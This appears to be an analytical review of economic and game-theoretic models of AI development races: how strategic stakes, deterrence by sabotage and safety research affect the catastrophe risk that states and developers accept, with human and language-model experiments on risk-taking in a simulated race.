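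### When a catastrophe would destroy the winner too

A state that loses control of its own superintelligence is destroyed along with everyone else. A larger strategic stake can still give it reason to take more risk, because it has to compare that catastrophe with defeat as well as with peace.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop the technology, and it regards subjugation by China as no better than extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

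The example can be made more general. Let extinction be worth 0 and secure independence 1, let L be the value of living under the rival's dominance, and let q be the chance that the rival wins if the state holds back. If the state is sure to win by racing and wants only security, racing is worthwhile as long as

risk of catastrophe ≤ q × (1 − L).

If the chance of losing by holding back (q) is 20 percent, the state should accept a risk of up to 20 percent when subjugation is as bad as extinction, 10 percent when it is halfway between extinction and independence, and 2 percent when it is nearly as good as independence (L = 0.9). A larger strategic stake, meaning a lower L, therefore raises the acceptable risk even though the catastrophe would destroy the winner too. But the acceptable risk never exceeds q. That limit does not apply to a state that wants supremacy for its own sake. If such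 a state values dominance at twice as much as secure independence, and sees subjugation as equal to extinction, it should accept a risk of up to 60 percent.

This calculation holds the catastrophe constant while the stake grows. That may be wrong, because the power that makes a superintelligence decisive also makes it more destructive if it escapes. Suppose that halving a system's power halves both the loser's losses and the damage the system would do out of control. The acceptable risk then stays the same, because both sides of the condition are halved. On this assumption, more powerful AI gives a state no reason to take greater risks until the possible damage reaches extinction and can't get any worse.

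Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race make it self-defeating. A lead is decisive only if capability jumps very quickly, because rivals could see a gradual lead coming and would steal the technology or attack. But a rapid jump leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and racing shortens that time further and moves researchers away from safety. Even if the state keeps control, the few people who run the system could dominate their own country, so a democracy that wins the race might cease to be a democracy.

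They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their argument shows only that the actual risk increases along with the acceptable risk. The state in their example should still race, but they argue that both states would be better off if neither did, and that the states can reach this outcome if they trust each other. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. If racing alone gave a payoff of 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be 50 percent sure, and if it gave more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The case for cooperation therefore depends on W, because a larger advantage to the lone racer requires more trust.

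Katzke and Futerman's case differs from Roussel and colleagues' model because, if both states pause, nobody builds superintelligence and both stay secure. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause only makes development safe, and one of the two states still wins. At W = 1, two evenly matched states that both pause each face an even chance of subordination. An agreement not to build the technology therefore does more to prevent a race than an agreement to build it carefully, provided each side can check the other's compliance.

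Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoff tables. They begin with a view they reject, in which a lone racer gets 4, two restrained states get 3 each, two racers get 2 each, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for two racers to 1 to account for the dangers of a race, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

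On those numbers, however, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact values, and their argument relies more on a state's power to influence its rival. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of holding back when the state races, restraint is worthwhile if it raises that chance to at least 47 percent. In a footnote, they add that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If it is so bad that the payoff when both states race is below 0, a state should hold back even against a rival that is certain to race.

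In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can also wait until they understand the technology well enough to use it without risk. Each state loses 1 in a disaster and e if a rival wins. The researchers call e enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues do, and assume it is below 1, so losing to a rival is always better than a disaster. Even so, raising e never makes the safest outcome in the model safer, and often makes it more dangerous.

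If two states are level and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected loss of e/2. A deployment is decisive if it either wins the race or causes a disaster. In the cases that Stafford and colleagues solve exactly, neither state deploys a limited early version if e/2 is less than the share of decisive deployments that end in disaster. When e is 0.2, a state will tolerate disaster in up to 10 percent of decisive deployments, and this limit rises toward 50 percent as e approaches 1. The tolerated risk grows in proportion to the strategic stake, even though a disaster would harm both states equally.

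A state's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderate rival usually doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Against a bitter rival, a laggard that is fairly close to the leader cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a larger effect on who wins. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is within certain limits.

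### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper, propose deterring states from racing by making success unlikely. They argue that any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence threatens all the others, whether the state succeeds or loses control of the AI. The others therefore have good reason to disrupt the project, first by covertly interfering with the AI's training and then, if necessary, by openly launching cyberattacks and striking data centres. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers, and they believe it already exists.

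Sabotage would reduce the expected prize without changing what the prize is worth. In the worked example, at W = 0.6 the laggard gains 0.04 by racing while the leader pauses, so the threat of sabotage would deter it if the expected loss were 0.05. At W = 1 the gain is 0.15, so the expected loss would have to be about three times as large. But a more decisive technology also gives rivals a stronger reason to carry out the sabotage. Whether a larger stake makes racing more attractive then depends on how much more willing they become to do so.

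Deterrence works only if each side believes the threat, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why deterrence might fail. Computer chips and algorithms keep improving, so a state may eventually be able to train a dangerous system without large data centres that an enemy can see. Better security could also defeat cyberattacks and leave missiles as the only option. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was about to succeed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other over an apparently harmless project, but they think either might if it saw the other's AI improving rapidly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities.

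Katzke and Futerman list the three conditions under which a state could race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. The state could hide its project, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work given the energy, chips and people the project would need. Or its rivals could choose not to attack because they thought they had a good enough chance of winning. That requires a very close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

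## Models of safety gains under a fixed and a moving risk tolerance

Agreements and threats of sabotage are meant to slow a race. Safety research instead produces better ways to test or control AI, which lower the danger at any given speed. How much of that improvement lasts depends on how fast developers then choose to go.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is

p = a × x,

where x is the speed of development and a is the danger that each unit of speed adds. Speed can also stand for how capable a system is or how widely its developer deploys it. Safety work lowers a. A developer with an a of 0.8 and a speed of 0.125 runs a 10 percent risk. If researchers find a method that halves a and the developer doesn't change its speed, the risk falls to 5 percent.

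### Three ways to choose a speed

A developer with a fixed risk tolerance of 10 percent always goes as fast as that limit allows. When *a* halves, the developer doubles its speed to 0.25 and the risk returns to 10 percent, so it uses the whole safety gain to go faster.

Another developer might recalculate its best speed each time. It has a fallback F, and success adds B for each unit of speed, so it maximises

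(1 − ax) × (F + xB).

Going slightly faster adds B if there is no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − ax, but it also adds a to the chance of losing F + xB. The gain and the loss are equal when

p = 1/2 − aF/(2B).

If F and B are both 1 and a is 0.8, the developer chooses a 10 percent risk, as before. When the safety method lowers a to 0.4, the developer increases its speed sixfold, to 0.75, and the risk it chooses triples to 30 percent.

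Doubling B while a stays at 0.8 also raises the chosen risk to 30 percent. The developer cares only about the extra prize per unit of risk, B/a, and a safety breakthrough that halves a doubles this ratio just as doubling B does. Realised gains have the opposite effect, so if a halves and the fallback doubles, the chosen risk stays at 10 percent.

The third possibility is that the developer can't go as fast as it would like, because it lacks chips or skilled staff or because the law limits its speed. In that case, halving a halves the risk. The next table compares the three cases, with F and B set to 1.

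| Danger per unit of speed (a) | Risk with a fixed 10% tolerance | Risk if the developer recalculates | Risk if it recalculates but can't exceed a speed of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 7.5% |

In the last column, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it. When a is 1, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using, so the developer keeps its fallback and runs no risk. Moderate improvements lead it to start using the technology, and further improvements lower the risk only after the developer reaches the cap.

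While the cap binds, a larger prize does not affect risk either. A legal limit can stay fixed as the prize grows, but a chip shortage may not last, because a developer that expects more revenue can pay for more chips.

### When safety work backfires

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, analyses a single developer with a similar model. Risk compensation means using a system more dangerously because it has become safer, as drivers may do when their cars improve. Philip Trammell, who also co-wrote one of the growth models above, lets C stand for capability and S for the amount of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the developer's payoff if it survives is C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, which gives

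risk = 1 − e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, the risk is always 63 percent, however much safety work anyone does. If k is 1, the risk is zero when S is 1 or less, 39 percent when S is 2 and 53 percent when S is 4. Trammell considers a positive k more plausible, so his basic model predicts that safety work will backfire. He leaves out another effect, which is that outside safety research can lead the developer to do less of its own.

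He illustrates the effect with heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers put people off. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would cause more deaths. Air travel shows both stages of the table's last column. Nobody would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by getting people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain little from flying more recklessly.

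The size of the effect therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI companies were holding back at all, and thought they might continue at full speed until they either succeeded or caused a catastrophe. In that case, developers would not offset any of the gains from safety work by taking more risk. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but he expects more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, so he expects developers to offset more of those gains then.

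The developer's response also depends on the kind of safety work. Halving a cuts the risk by more percentage points at high speeds than at low ones, which encourages the developer to go faster. Suppose instead that researchers make every speed up to 0.125 completely safe, and that each unit beyond it adds 0.8 to the risk, as before. The recalculating developer then raises its speed only to 0.1875 and accepts a 5 percent risk, half of what it accepted before. The safe range acts like a larger fallback because the developer can collect those gains without risking catastrophe. Trammell recommends this kind of work, which makes medium-capability systems much safer without doing the same for the most capable ones.

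Developers can also misjudge how well a method works. If they wrongly believe that a method has halved a from 0.8, a developer with a fixed tolerance of 10 percent runs a 20 percent risk. The recalculating developer thinks it is taking a 30 percent risk and actually takes 60 percent. If the method does halve a but nobody believes it, both developers keep their old speed and the risk falls to 5 percent. Research that corrects such mistakes can therefore reduce risk even if it makes no system safer. The same commenter thought that much technical safety work has this benefit, because it gives developers a shared view of the danger and makes the most optimistic one less likely to press ahead.

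### Whether publishing a safety method can raise the risk

One worry about sharing safety techniques is that they may persuade a selfish developer to launch a system that humanity would prefer to delay. The earlier timing rule, with r as the yearly chance that something else destroys the decision-maker, can test this. If safety work removes a fraction g of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

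p = r / (r + g).

Let g be 10 percent. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, humanity should launch when the AI risk is about 1 percent. A government that cares only about its own survival, and believes it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, should launch when the AI risk is about 9 percent.

Suppose the risk today is 12 percent, and a newly published method cuts it to 6 percent. The government launches at once, although humanity would rather wait. Without the method, the government would have waited 2.8 years and launched at 9 percent risk, so publication makes the launch earlier and safer.

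Publication raises the risk only if something would have stopped the government during those 2.8 years, such as an international agreement holding everyone to the 1 percent standard. Ignoring the small danger from other causes in the meantime, the method does more harm than good if the chance of such an agreement was above 38 percent. If the method had cut the risk only to 9 percent, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. Small improvements that barely make a launch attractive are therefore the most likely to increase the risk.

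The government in this example chooses only when to launch. If it can also choose how powerful a system to build, as the recalculating developer can, a safety method can increase the risk even when no agreement was likely.

### Safety gains in a calibrated race

In the race model described earlier, Gan varies the safety yield, the amount of protective knowledge that a month of safety research produces. The first column shows the yield relative to the baseline, and each company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety throughout.

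| Safety yield | Risk if research stays at 50% of computing power | Research share the racing companies choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

At 1.25 times the baseline yield, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies didn't change speed. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Speeding up cancels 3 of the 12 points, or 26 percent of the gain. At the two higher yields, it cancels 34 and 29 percent. The share is smaller at the highest yield because the companies have reached the model's upper limit on research and can't speed up any further.

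These companies lie between the fixed-tolerance developer, which gives back 100 percent of a safety gain, and the capped developer, which gives back nothing. The recalculating developer in the example gives back 500 percent, adding 25 points of risk after a gain of 5. Gan's companies respond much less, partly because extra computing power has diminishing returns. Under his formula for arrival dates, raising research's share of computing power from 50 to 61 percent brings the finish forward by only about a month.

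With a higher yield, each month of delay also removes a larger share of the remaining danger, but less danger remains. These effects nearly cancel at the racing speed, where a 10 percent higher yield lowers the value of a month's delay by only 2 percent, but at the much slower pace of the common rule it lowers that value by 33 percent. The common rule therefore allows research to rise from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of computing power when the yield rises by a quarter, though the risk still falls.

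The first row of the table contradicts the simple model, in which developers slow down when the technology becomes more dangerous. When safety research is less productive, waiting adds too little protection to justify the lost time, and the companies race as fast as they can. At half the baseline yield of safety research, Gan finds no speed that all three companies would want to keep.

Gan also models a higher safety budget, which requires every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety. The racing risk then falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The companies put the remaining 75 percent into research and leave none for customers. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have been about 46 percent if research had stayed at 50 percent, so the increase in research again cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety budget leaves a risk of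 4.1 percent.

He applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but the companies have as much reason to race as before.

### Limits on monthly risk and limits on speed

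A fixed tolerance can apply to each month or to the whole period of development, and the two can have very different effects. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan studies a single leading developer that must keep the hazard below 4.9 percent a month. When the hazard reaches the limit, the developer slows down and moves computing power from capability research to safety.

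At the baseline productivity of safety research, the monthly risk limit delays development by 12 months and leaves a total risk of catastrophe of 64.5 percent. If safety research is half as productive, the delay is 33 months and the total risk is 88 percent, because the developer spends many more months near the limit. Better safety methods therefore reduce both the delay and the total risk under the same monthly limit, so a fixed monthly limit is not a fixed tolerance for total risk.

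A rule that fixes the shares of computing power works like a speed cap. Gan considers one that limits capability research to 7.7 percent and reserves a large share for safety. Development finishes 12 months late however productive safety research is, so the whole gain from better safety methods is lower risk. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the rule reduces it to about 40 percent when safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, 16 percent at the baseline and 7 percent at one and a half times the baseline.

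If safety research achieves nothing, however, the same rule raises the risk by 5 points. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from each month that a powerful system is in use, and slower development adds more of these months. The simple formula p = ax leaves this out, so it overstates the benefit of a speed cap when safety research is unproductive.

### Telling a fixed tolerance from a recalculated one

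A developer that recalculates its risk every time can still accept the same risk for years, so constant risk doesn't prove that its tolerance is fixed. If the fallback is zero, the formula for the recalculating developer gives a risk of 50 percent whatever the values of a and B. The figure depends on how danger grows with speed. It is 63 percent in Trammell's basic model and 33 percent in a variant where danger grows with the square of capability, but it stays constant in both.

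A developer with a positive fallback can also run a constant risk if its fallback and prize grow at the same rate, or if *a* falls as fast as its fallback grows. The second case could easily occur in practice, since a successful company may get richer while its safety methods improve.

An observer can tell the rules apart only if one factor changes while the others stay the same. The next table starts with *a* at 0.8 and *B* at 1, where the capped developer would go much faster without its cap.

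| What changes | Fixed tolerance | Recalculates, fallback of 1 | Recalculates, no fallback | Held back by a speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 10% risk |
| Danger per unit of speed halves | Speed doubles, 10% risk | Speed rises sixfold, 30% risk | Speed doubles, 50% risk | Same speed, 5% risk |
| Prize doubles | No change | Speed triples, 30% risk | No change | No change |
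| Fallback rises by 0.1 | No change | Speed falls 40%, 6% risk | Speed falls 8%, 46% risk | No change |
| Cap rises by a tenth | No change | No change | No change | Speed rises 10%, 11% risk |

A developer with a fixed risk tolerance and one that recalculates its tolerance but has no fallback respond in the same way to a safety improvement or a larger prize. Their responses differ only if the fallback changes.

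If bad news about safety raises a from 0.8 to 1, a developer with a fixed risk tolerance slows by 20 percent, but one that recalculates its tolerance with a fallback of 1 stops.

Real events seldom change only the danger or only the prize. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. It makes AI more reliable, which may make companies comfortable releasing more capable models but also makes their products easier to sell. A company that sped up afterwards could have been responding to the lower danger or to the larger prize. A jump in demand that carries no new information about safety would be a cleaner test, as would a new limit on the supply of chips.

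Observers also have to wait long enough for a developer to respond. Drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, and Trammell thinks such lags help explain why many studies find little risk compensation. In the first months after a safety improvement, a developer that will later speed up looks the same as one that has reached its cap. Outsiders can't observe the danger per unit of speed, so they would have to rely on signs such as the time between releases, the share of computing power that goes to research, and the company's own risk estimates.

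## Experiments on stakes, contests and risk-taking

In an experiment, researchers can raise the stakes and hold everything else constant, whereas a real developer's prize, fallback and danger usually change together. Economists have run such experiments with simple gambles since at least 1980, and more recently with contests and a simulated AI race.

### Larger stakes without a rival

Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward Risk*, offered gambles for real money to 330 people in six Indian farming villages. Each person chose one option from a list and then tossed a coin. The safest option paid 50 rupees for certain, and the riskiest gave an even chance of 200 rupees or nothing. Binswanger started with one-hundredth of these amounts, then raised them to one-tenth, and finally offered the full amounts to 118 heads of household, when a single choice could be worth more than a labourer's monthly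 income.

As the stakes rose, the villagers became more cautious. The share choosing the two boldest options fell from 34 percent at the lowest stakes to 20 percent at the middle level and 8 percent at the highest. When Binswanger asked how they would choose if the amounts were ten times larger again, only one of the 118 picked a bold option.

*Examining Risk Preferences under High Monetary Incentives* (Kachelmeier and Shehata, 1992) describes a similar test in China, where some participants could earn three times their normal monthly income in two hours. The size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on risk-taking. But even at the highest stakes, people asked for much more than the average payoff to give up a small chance of winning. A company far behind in a race also has a small chance of a large gain, so higher stakes may not make it as cautious as a company with an even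 chance of winning.

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) reports the best-known experiment, which had 212 participants, mostly students. Each made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the tenth. The point at which someone switched to the riskier gamble shows how much risk they would accept. A person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer gamble in the first four choices and the riskier one after that.

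Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times the original stakes, the riskier gamble paid $346.50 or $9. The last column of the table shows the highest chance of the bad payoff that participants would accept, calculated from the average number of safe choices.

| Size of payoffs | Safe choices out of ten, hypothetical money | Safe choices out of ten, real money | Highest chance of the bad payoff accepted, real money |
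|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not asked | 5.2 | 38% |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 | 22% |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 | 18% |

As the stakes rose, the accepted risk fell by about half with real money but hardly changed with hypothetical money. Of the 93 people who made both kinds of choice at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less cautious. People seem to underestimate how careful they would be with a lot at stake, which is a reason to be wary of surveys about enormous hypothetical benefits. Binswanger's villagers could predict their own choices fairly well, but only after playing for substantial sums.

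The highest stakes were tested on few people, 19 at 50 times the low payoffs and 18 at 90 times. Everyone also made the low-stakes choices first, so an effect of the order could be mistaken for an effect of the stakes. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: Comment*, compared people who chose at small payoffs and then at payoffs ten times larger with people who saw only the larger payoffs. The first group averaged 5.3 safe choices at the small payoffs and 6.4 at the larger ones. The second group averaged 6.0, so about a third of the apparent increase came from the order.

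The result held in a cleaner test reported in Holt and Laury's reply, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005). Most of the 216 students saw payoffs of only one size. Multiplying real payoffs by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying hypothetical payoffs by 20 raised it from 5.6 to 5.7.

### What larger stakes show about the break-even risk

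In Binswanger's and Holt and Laury's experiments, the safer option grew as fast as the riskier one, so they test what happens when the fallback and the prize grow in proportion, not when only the prize grows. People accepted less risk as the stakes grew, as the bounded utility function in the first section predicts. If value were proportional to money, they would have accepted the same risk at every scale.

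Holt and Laury fitted their data with a utility function whose curvature rises with the amount of money, from about 0.3 at $3.85 to 1.8 at $346.50. The function has a ceiling, but this is weak support for the growth models that put a low limit on acceptable extinction risk. The function gets 99 percent of the way to its ceiling at $1,000, so winning a million dollars would be worth only about 1 percent more than winning a thousand, which few people would accept. It describes choices over a few hundred dollars well, but it doesn't show where, or whether, the value of much larger prizes levels off.

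The experiments also provide some evidence on how realised gains affect risk-taking. In Holt and Laury's original study, participants made a last set of low-stakes choices after the high-stakes round. Of the 46 people who had won $77 in that round, 21 chose as they had at the start, 11 became more cautious and 14 less cautious. In the Indian villages, richer people were slightly less averse to risk, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Attitudes Toward Risk: Theoretical Implications of an Experiment in Rural India*, Binswanger (1981) rejects the idea that people judge a gamble by adding its payoffs to their total wealth.

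These results are consistent with the theory that realised gains make a developer more careful, because that effect depends on the next gamble putting the gains at risk. The people who had won $77 could not lose it in the last round, and the villagers risked hardly any of their existing wealth in their gambles. Both groups were like the founder in the first section whose savings would survive the company's failure.

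### Contests with fewer winners

Adding rivals changes the choice, because a gamble that lowers a contestant's average score may still raise their chance of coming first. Suppose ten people compete for a total of £100. Each can take a guaranteed score of 10 or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of scoring 15 and a 60 percent chance of scoring 0. The gamble's average score is only 6.

If the top five win £20 each, and ties are broken at random, a contestant whose nine rivals play safe has a 50 percent chance of winning by playing safe and a 40 percent chance by gambling. Playing safe is also better if all nine rivals gamble, because it then wins 73 percent of the time. If one winner takes the whole £100 and the nine rivals play safe, the chances are 10 percent by playing safe and 40 percent by gambling. If the rivals all gamble, playing safe wins only 1 percent of the time, so all ten contestants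 gamble. The total prize is £100 in both contests, and doubling it would not change the best choice in either, as long as contestants value money in proportion to its amount.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review six experimental studies of tournaments, including those of Nieken and Sliwka (2010), Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), and Spadoni and colleagues (2018). They conclude that participants often take more risk when it improves their ranking, when their chance of winning is low, or when fewer contestants share the prize. They also cite work linking risk-taking to a contestant's current position, gender and earlier wins or losses.

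This is consistent with the race models, in which the gap between winning and losing matters more than the absolute size of the prize. But a tournament contestant who gambles and fails usually loses only the contest, while an AI developer may also destroy its existing business and harm people outside the race. Those losses could make it more careful than the contestants were.

### A simulated AI race

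Fernández Domingos and Han built a game in which the winner can lose everything by taking risks. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns a player more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe.

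The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, and the two share the prize if they tie. A winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is

risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

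The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers face no setback and keep what they earned along the way.

The next table gives average payoffs, in units, calculated from these rules, and the share of Unsafe choices participants made from the second round on. The column for a single Unsafe move assumes a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a rival that is always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against a rival that is always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
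|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe, and it adds only 10 percentage points of risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Players are therefore tempted to play Unsafe at every level of maximum risk. When both always play Unsafe at the highest level, each earns about an eighth of what they would have earned by staying Safe.

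Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often with a 90 percent maximum than with 60 percent, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how people played, and Unsafe choices were more common there. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but its averages and regression estimates both show less Unsafe play at the two higher maximums.)

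Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, which suggests they did not have a fixed risk tolerance. At the 60 percent maximum, a typical participant who played Unsafe 56 percent of the time would face a 34 percent chance of a setback after winning. To keep that risk at 34 percent under the 90 percent maximum, participants would have had to cut their Unsafe choices to about 37 percent. They didn't cut them at all, and the risk they accepted rose to about 51 percent. With more than 100 people in each group, a cut that large would have been easy to detect. In this game, people kept roughly the same speed and let the risk change, like the speed-capped developer in the previous section, even though nothing capped their speed.

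The remaining findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 people. When a participant's own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. In the preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own typical level of Unsafe play, the estimate falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe throughout.

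The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was further ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. After a round in which the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were higher for participants who were further ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations can be read as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken alone.

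The experiment's prize was worth only £2, and Holt and Laury's results suggest that people would have been more cautious with much more money at stake. The races were also short, and players earned at most 2.4 units a round, compared with a prize of 100, so nobody built up much to protect before the end. A company with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue already has much more to protect.

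The risk also fell only on the winner, whose own choices caused any setback. In the race models, by contrast, a rival's mistake can destroy a careful company. Shared danger could make people more reckless, since caution no longer fully protects them, or more careful, since they would be gambling with someone else's earnings. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

### Language models in the same race

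Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven commercial language models play the game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-authored this study, so the two studies are not independent.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Each model's behaviour fell within a narrow range, whereas people varied from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe.

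The best predictor of choices also varied between models. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two Gemini models. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

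These choices may involve little strategy. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Relabeling the two options could also change its play, although the rules were the same. The seven models may understand the game better, but the study presents its findings as exploratory and limited to the prompts it used.

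The prize has no cash value to a language model, so raising it would only change a number in the prompt. People in Holt and Laury's experiments barely reacted when hypothetical payoffs were raised. Pham and colleagues mention an earlier study that scaled up the payoffs of a game for language models. The models' cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs, but the effect varied by model and language and was sometimes the opposite of what the theory predicted.

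### An experiment that would vary the prize

Both AI race studies fixed the prize at 100 units, so they can't show whether a larger prize leads to more risk-taking. They show only how people and models behave when facing rivals and different levels of danger.

A simple experiment with three groups could separate the effects of the prize and the fallback on the risk people accept. Each participant would have a sum of money, the fallback, which they could keep or gamble for a larger prize, with a stated chance of losing everything. As in Holt and Laury's design, participants would say whether they would gamble at each of a series of risks, and the experimenter would then pick one of those risks at random and carry out their choice with real money. The first group would have a fallback of £10 and a prize of £20. The second would have the same fallback but a prize of £100, and the third would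 have a fallback of £50 and a prize of £100.

People with a fixed risk tolerance would accept the same risk in every group. Under the formula in the first section, people who weigh the prize against the fallback should accept more risk in the second group than in the first or third. The third group's prize and fallback are both five times the first group's, similar to the changes made by Binswanger and by Holt and Laury. If value is proportional to money, the first and third groups should accept the same risk. If the value function is bounded, the third should accept less.

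Three more groups could make the same choices with a rival competing for the prize. To test the race models, the experiment would raise the winner's and loser's payoffs together for some pairs and only the winner's for others. The models predict more risk-taking only when the proportional gap between the two payoffs widens. A failed gamble should wipe out both players' fallbacks, and perhaps a donation to charity, so that people who hadn't chosen the risk would also bear some of the loss. Over many rounds, players could build up earnings that the next gamble would put at risk, which would test whether realised gains make people more careful.

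The study would need about 136 people per group, or more than 800 for six groups, to detect a difference as big as the one between the 10 and 60 percent maximums in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Those figures assume that players don't influence each other, but paired players do, so the study would need more people. Running the experiment in a low-income area, as Binswanger did with his, would make the prizes large relative to participants' incomes at a reasonable cost.

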